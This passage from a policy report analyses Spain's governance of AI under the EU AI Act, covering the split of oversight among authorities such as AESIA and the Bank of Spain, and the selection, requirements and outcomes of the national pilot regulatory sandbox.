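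The EU side of the comparison changed in 2025. Ireland's data protection authority, which takes the lead on Meta for the EU, had asked the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, for a common position. In December 2024 the board accepted that a company's "legitimate interest" could justify training AI on personal data under certain conditions. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with the training and began in late May, after making changes that included clearer notices and an easier way for users to object. A German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it.

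This supports Arnal's conclusion, because the EU moved from a standstill to permitting the training without changing the text. It fits less well with the premise about 46 authorities, since they agreed on a single answer for Meta. Reaching that agreement delayed the training by about eight months compared with the UK.

The line between a rule and its application is also less clear than Arnal suggests. Legislators chose the phrase "legitimate interest", which is so open that regulators had to decide what it meant for AI. The case concerns one company and one source of training data. It shows that regulators delayed Meta, but not how much innovation Europe lost as a result.

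The AI Act provides better evidence for the argument. EU legislators postponed its high-risk rules partly because member states were late with their national arrangements. Spain, for example, is missing a law.

### Whether Spain risks the same problem

Arnal's article is not about AESIA, and Elcano's other texts on AI policy do not assess the agency, so applying the article's argument to Spain's authorities is an inference from the draft organic law.

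In one respect, the Spanish split is safer than the one Arnal describes, because the Spanish bill mostly gives each authority a separate field, whereas data protection authorities in different countries apply the same rules to the same kinds of activity. Part of the division also comes from the AI Act rather than from Spain. The Act provides for financial supervisors and product safety authorities to oversee AI in their sectors, and it requires special independence for supervisors of police and border systems.

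Still, the fields overlap. All the authorities would apply the same requirements on risk management and human oversight, but could interpret them differently. For example, three companies could use the same credit-scoring software and answer to three authorities. The Bank of Spain would supervise a bank's system and the CNMV an investment firm's, while a lender that neither of them supervises would apparently fall to AESIA by default. An employer that screens CVs with AI would answer to AESIA under the AI Act and to the data protection agency for its use of personal data.

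The bill has two safeguards against conflicting decisions. An authority whose decision may affect another's powers must first ask the other for its opinion, which is due within ten working days. AESIA would also chair a joint commission in which the authorities exchange information and try to agree on common criteria. But the commission's decisions would not bind the judiciary's council or independent administrative authorities such as the data protection agency, so AESIA could call a meeting about a disagreement with these bodies but could not settle it.

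Spain's risk is therefore real but smaller than the one in Arnal's example, and companies that stay within one field should seldom notice it. The risk of fragmentation is greater at EU level, where 27 countries are each dividing the work among several authorities. Spain could reduce its share of that risk by requiring the joint commission to publish common interpretations and any authority that departs from them to explain why.

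### AlgorithmWatch's criticism

In 2023 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decision-making, criticised the plans for AESIA for favouring industry and leaving civil society little room.

The statute supports the second half of the criticism, since it reserves no seat on the governing council for civil society. But it reserves none for industry either. A single outside expert represents the AI "ecosystem" as a whole, and the government and the agency's director hold the other eight seats, so ministers have far more control over AESIA than companies do.

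Industry's advantage lies more in what AESIA does. Several of its statutory powers concern helping companies develop and adopt AI, and AESIA says its outreach has focused on the sectors and companies most directly affected by the AI Act. The public mailbox does little to offset this, since people can only use it to ask questions and get no say in the agency's work.

The draft organic law would let any person or organisation file a complaint about a breach of the AI Act through a single window at AESIA, which would have ten working days to pass it to the right authority. Employees who report breaches would have whistleblower protection. However, a complainant, such as a civil society group, would not become a party to any penalty proceedings just by filing a complaint.

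## The pilot regulatory sandbox

Spain's AI pilot gave participants guidance on how to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems but, unlike some regulatory sandboxes, did not exempt them from certain rules while they tested a product. BOE's *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023), the decree that created the pilot, left data protection, intellectual property and product law in force, and participants remained liable for harm caused by their own breaches or negligence. CNMC's *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023), the Spanish competition authority's report on the draft decree, called the arrangement the opposite of an exemption, because participants submitted to requirements not yet in force.

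### The pilot and the permanent sandbox

The decree governing the pilot could last at most 36 months, until November 2026, and would lapse sooner if the AI Act became applicable in Spain. EU legislators were still negotiating the Act in 2023, so the decree used the EU Council's position of November 2022 as its reference text.

The finished pilot does not fulfil Spain's duty to have a national sandbox under Article 57 of the Act. An Article 57 sandbox gives participants more legal protection than the pilot did. A company that follows the authority's guidance there in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, and it can use the authority's exit report as evidence of compliance. In the pilot, a company's assessment of its own compliance had no effect outside the programme.

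The draft organic law assigns the permanent sandbox to AESIA. Other market surveillance authorities could open additional sandboxes in the fields they supervise, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the press release on the pilot's closing event. The authorities responsible for public policy and fundamental rights in those fields would have to take part.

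### From announcement to selection

Spain and the European Commission presented the pilot in Brussels in June 2022. Companies could pre-register from October 2023, a month before the decree (ESMARTCITY, 2023). The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) began accepting applications on 23 December 2024, thirteen months after the decree. The call closed on 30 January 2025.

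Companies and public bodies could apply if they were resident in Spain, had a permanent establishment there or belonged to a group with a Spanish representative. An organisation that used a system could join if the system's provider also took part. Participants received no payment. Systems had to be mature enough to go on the market or into service by the end of the pilot. The decree excluded military systems, social scoring, harmful manipulation and most live facial recognition by police. It allowed general-purpose systems and foundation models, but the first call was only for high-risk systems.

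The State Secretariat scored applications on criteria including innovation, social or business impact, transparency, maturity and the quality of the technical report. It then selected the two highest-scoring applications in each sector, provided they passed the minimum scores, and added one diagnostic system for variety. The scores below come from the final decision of 24 April 2025, *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial, 2025). The descriptions come from *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025), which announced the provisional selection three weeks earlier.

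| Sector | Provider | What the system does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores credit risk from bank transactions | 77.00 |
| Essential services | Galician ICT research centre | Processes transcripts of emergency calls | 65.45 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines | 78.85 |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds | 72.13 |
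| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the InfoJobs site | 77.08 |
| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects | 53.98 |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Monitors transport sites in real time | 81.50 |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects remote control of electricity distribution | 71.08 |
| Machinery | Airbus | Answers operators' questions about work instructions | 63.33 |
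| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls | 69.60 |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat and prevent sleep problems | 68.20 |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of metabolic disease | 60.45 |

The decision lists 29 rejected applications, which leaves three of the 44 unaccounted for. Eight of the 29 scored high enough to pass but were not among the top two in their sector. The Galician health service's tool for searching medical records was rejected with a score of 67.47, while Shakers was admitted with 53.98 because it had less competition in its sector. Selecting by sector was sensible for a programme meant to produce guidance for many sectors. However, no system from education, migration or justice took part, because the few applicants in those fields failed the minimum scores or did not show that their systems were high-risk.

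Nine applicants failed to show that their systems were high-risk. Some may have described the systems badly, but all were interested enough in the AI Act to volunteer. If so many of them could not establish which rules applied to their product, other companies will probably struggle too.

Not all of the selected systems are clearly high-risk. Veridas' *AI Sandbox in Spain* explains that the company entered its vending-machine age check because only high-risk systems qualified, and that it regards its identification and authentication products as low or minimal risk. Airbus's assistant may no longer be high-risk, since the 2026 amendments exclude from the definition of a safety component any functions that merely assist the user.

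### What participants had to do

Each participant first agreed an implementation plan with the State Secretariat, which set out the requirements it would work on. The decree lists these:

- a risk management system
- suitable training and test data
- technical documentation
- automatic logs
- transparency and instructions for users
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Participants worked from preliminary guides, attended meetings, which the decree planned as monthly, and reported which parts of the guides needed improvement. After changing its system, a provider assessed its own compliance and submitted the documents. The State Secretariat examined them and, if satisfied, asked the provider to present and defend its assessment. A provider that fell short had to correct the problems within three months or leave. Participants also had to prepare a plan for monitoring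 the system once it was on the market, a report on its effects on gender equality and a final report on their experience.

The State Secretariat mainly reviewed documents, although it could ask for specific tests. The Spanish version of the closing release from the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service describes this last phase as support for compliance, while the English version, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), describes it as "verification of compliance". The Spanish wording is closer to the decree, under which companies assessed themselves.

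The decree put the State Secretariat in charge of the pilot. One of its departments assessed applications, and the ministry's Office for Digital Spain 2030 supported participants with help from outside technical advisers. Accounts differ on who ran the pilot, probably because AESIA publishes the guides and presented the plans for future sandboxes at the closing event. The same State Secretary headed both the pilot and AESIA.

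### Herta's facial recognition system

BioSurveillance, made by the Barcelona company Herta, is the easiest system to trace through the pilot. It identifies several people at once in crowded, changing places. Herta applied with two products, but the decree allowed only one per provider, so the State Secretariat admitted BioSurveillance and rejected the lower-scoring BioObserver.

Herta's system took part in the sandbox from May 2025 to June 2026 and received a diploma at the end, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Herta claims a strategic milestone for European biometrics* (2026), a trade press report based on the company's account. Herta now presents itself as the first European facial recognition specialist prepared to work in public spaces in line with the AI Act, where the Act permits it.

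The diploma certifies participation, not compliance with the Act. Neither Herta's account nor the ministry's releases report the system's error rates, what Herta changed or whether the State Secretariat asked for tests. A city or stadium operator that wants to buy BioSurveillance should therefore ask for the evaluation report that every participant who finished was due to receive under the decree.

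### The guides

The pilot's main public product is a set of 16 guides on AESIA's website that explain how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. They are revised versions of the guides that participants used and are meant mainly for small companies and start-ups.

The guides have no legal force. The ministry calls them a practical reference until the European technical standards are ready. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but a company that follows a Spanish guide is not. The guides may still influence AESIA, which would find it hard to penalise a company for following advice on its own website. The Bank of Spain or the data protection agency would have less reason to defer to them.

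The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced their publication as a result of the sandbox on 11 December 2025, six months before it closed. Early publication helped companies outside the pilot, but the December versions could not reflect the participants' remaining work or the EU's amendments of July 2026.

### Objections to the draft decree

CECU (2023), a Spanish consumer federation, commented on an early draft in May 2023. It welcomed the pilot but objected to the short consultation period and to the choice of the Council's text, which protected people less than the version then before the European Parliament. It wanted participants to assess their systems' impact on fundamental rights. It also warned that Spain might test biometric surveillance of public spaces that the EU was about to ban.

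The final decree does not require a fundamental rights assessment, although the AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires one from public bodies and some private users of high-risk systems. CECU was partly right about biometrics. The decree excluded most live identification by police but not private or after-the-fact uses, and the State Secretariat admitted a system that recognises faces in crowds to the pilot. But EU legislators did not ban that technology outright, so the pilot did not test something wholly illegal.

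CECU also asked for civil society to have a role throughout. The decree lets the expert advisers contribute to the guides, a provision CECU had found missing from the draft, but it reserves no place for consumers or people affected by the systems. The final text moved closer to CECU's position on smaller points by listing life and health insurance as high-risk and making clear that public bodies can take part as providers.

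The CNMC reported in July 2023 and was mostly concerned with fair competition. Because participants would gain a certificate and products better adapted to the new rules, the CNMC wanted enough places for all or nearly all interested companies. It also asked the government to publish the lessons from the pilot and to make sure that only public authorities wrote the guides.

| CNMC objection to the draft | Final decree |
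|---|---|
| No definition of foundation models | Added one |
| Preference for public-sector applicants | Removed |
| Exclusion of systems built only for scientific research | Removed |
| Residence or establishment in Spain required | Kept, with a longer justification |
| One system per provider | Kept |
| Pilot ends when the AI Act enters into force | Ends when the Act becomes applicable |

Without the last change, the decree would have lapsed before anyone could apply, because the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost five months before the first call.

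The CNMC's worry about places was justified, since eight systems passed the assessment but did not get a place. Participants have also used the pilot in their marketing, as the CNMC's remarks about a certificate suggested they might. Herta advertises its diploma, and Veridas lists official recognition and validation of its product among the benefits. The free guides reduce but do not remove participants' advantage, because other companies did not get personal advice from the ministry.

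### Whether the pilot succeeded

The government argues that Spain got ahead of the EU rules and showed that companies can innovate while governments regulate. State Secretary María González Veracruz said at the closing event that regulation builds trust and can make companies more competitive. The ministry also wanted to use the guides to influence European standards, and it reports that the Commission's AI Office praised the initiative.

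Eleven of the 12 systems finished the sandbox. The ministry's closing release does not name the twelfth or explain what happened to it. The 92% completion rate is less impressive given that the participants had volunteered and the State Secretariat had picked them partly for mature systems and good paperwork. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from the sandbox. The result is also weak evidence of how companies without the staff to write a strong application would do.

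The programme was meant to produce usable guides, and it did. With 12 systems, it can't fairly be judged like a clinical trial. It is better judged by whether the guides save other companies time and money, but the ministry's releases contain no evidence on that. The CNMC quoted a Commission estimate that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system. The pilot was a chance to check that figure against 11 real cases, but the closing release gives no costs.

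The pilot was also slow. The ministry selected the systems almost three years after the Brussels presentation, and the closing event took place only seven weeks before the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, giving companies much more time to use the guides. One benefit of the late start was that the Act was final by the time participants began, so the guides could follow the law instead of a draft.

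Writing for Elcano, Arteaga and Ortega recommended pilot projects as a way to learn faster three years before Spain presented the sandbox, so any comparison with it is an inference. The pilot followed their suggested method, since companies tried out draft guides and the State Secretariat revised them, but it was hardly fast. Others can learn from the errors only if the government publishes them. The decree requires the State Secretariat to publish a report with conclusions and recommendations on its website. The most useful things it could include are which requirements gave participants the most trouble, how many participants needed the extra three months, and why one system did not finish.
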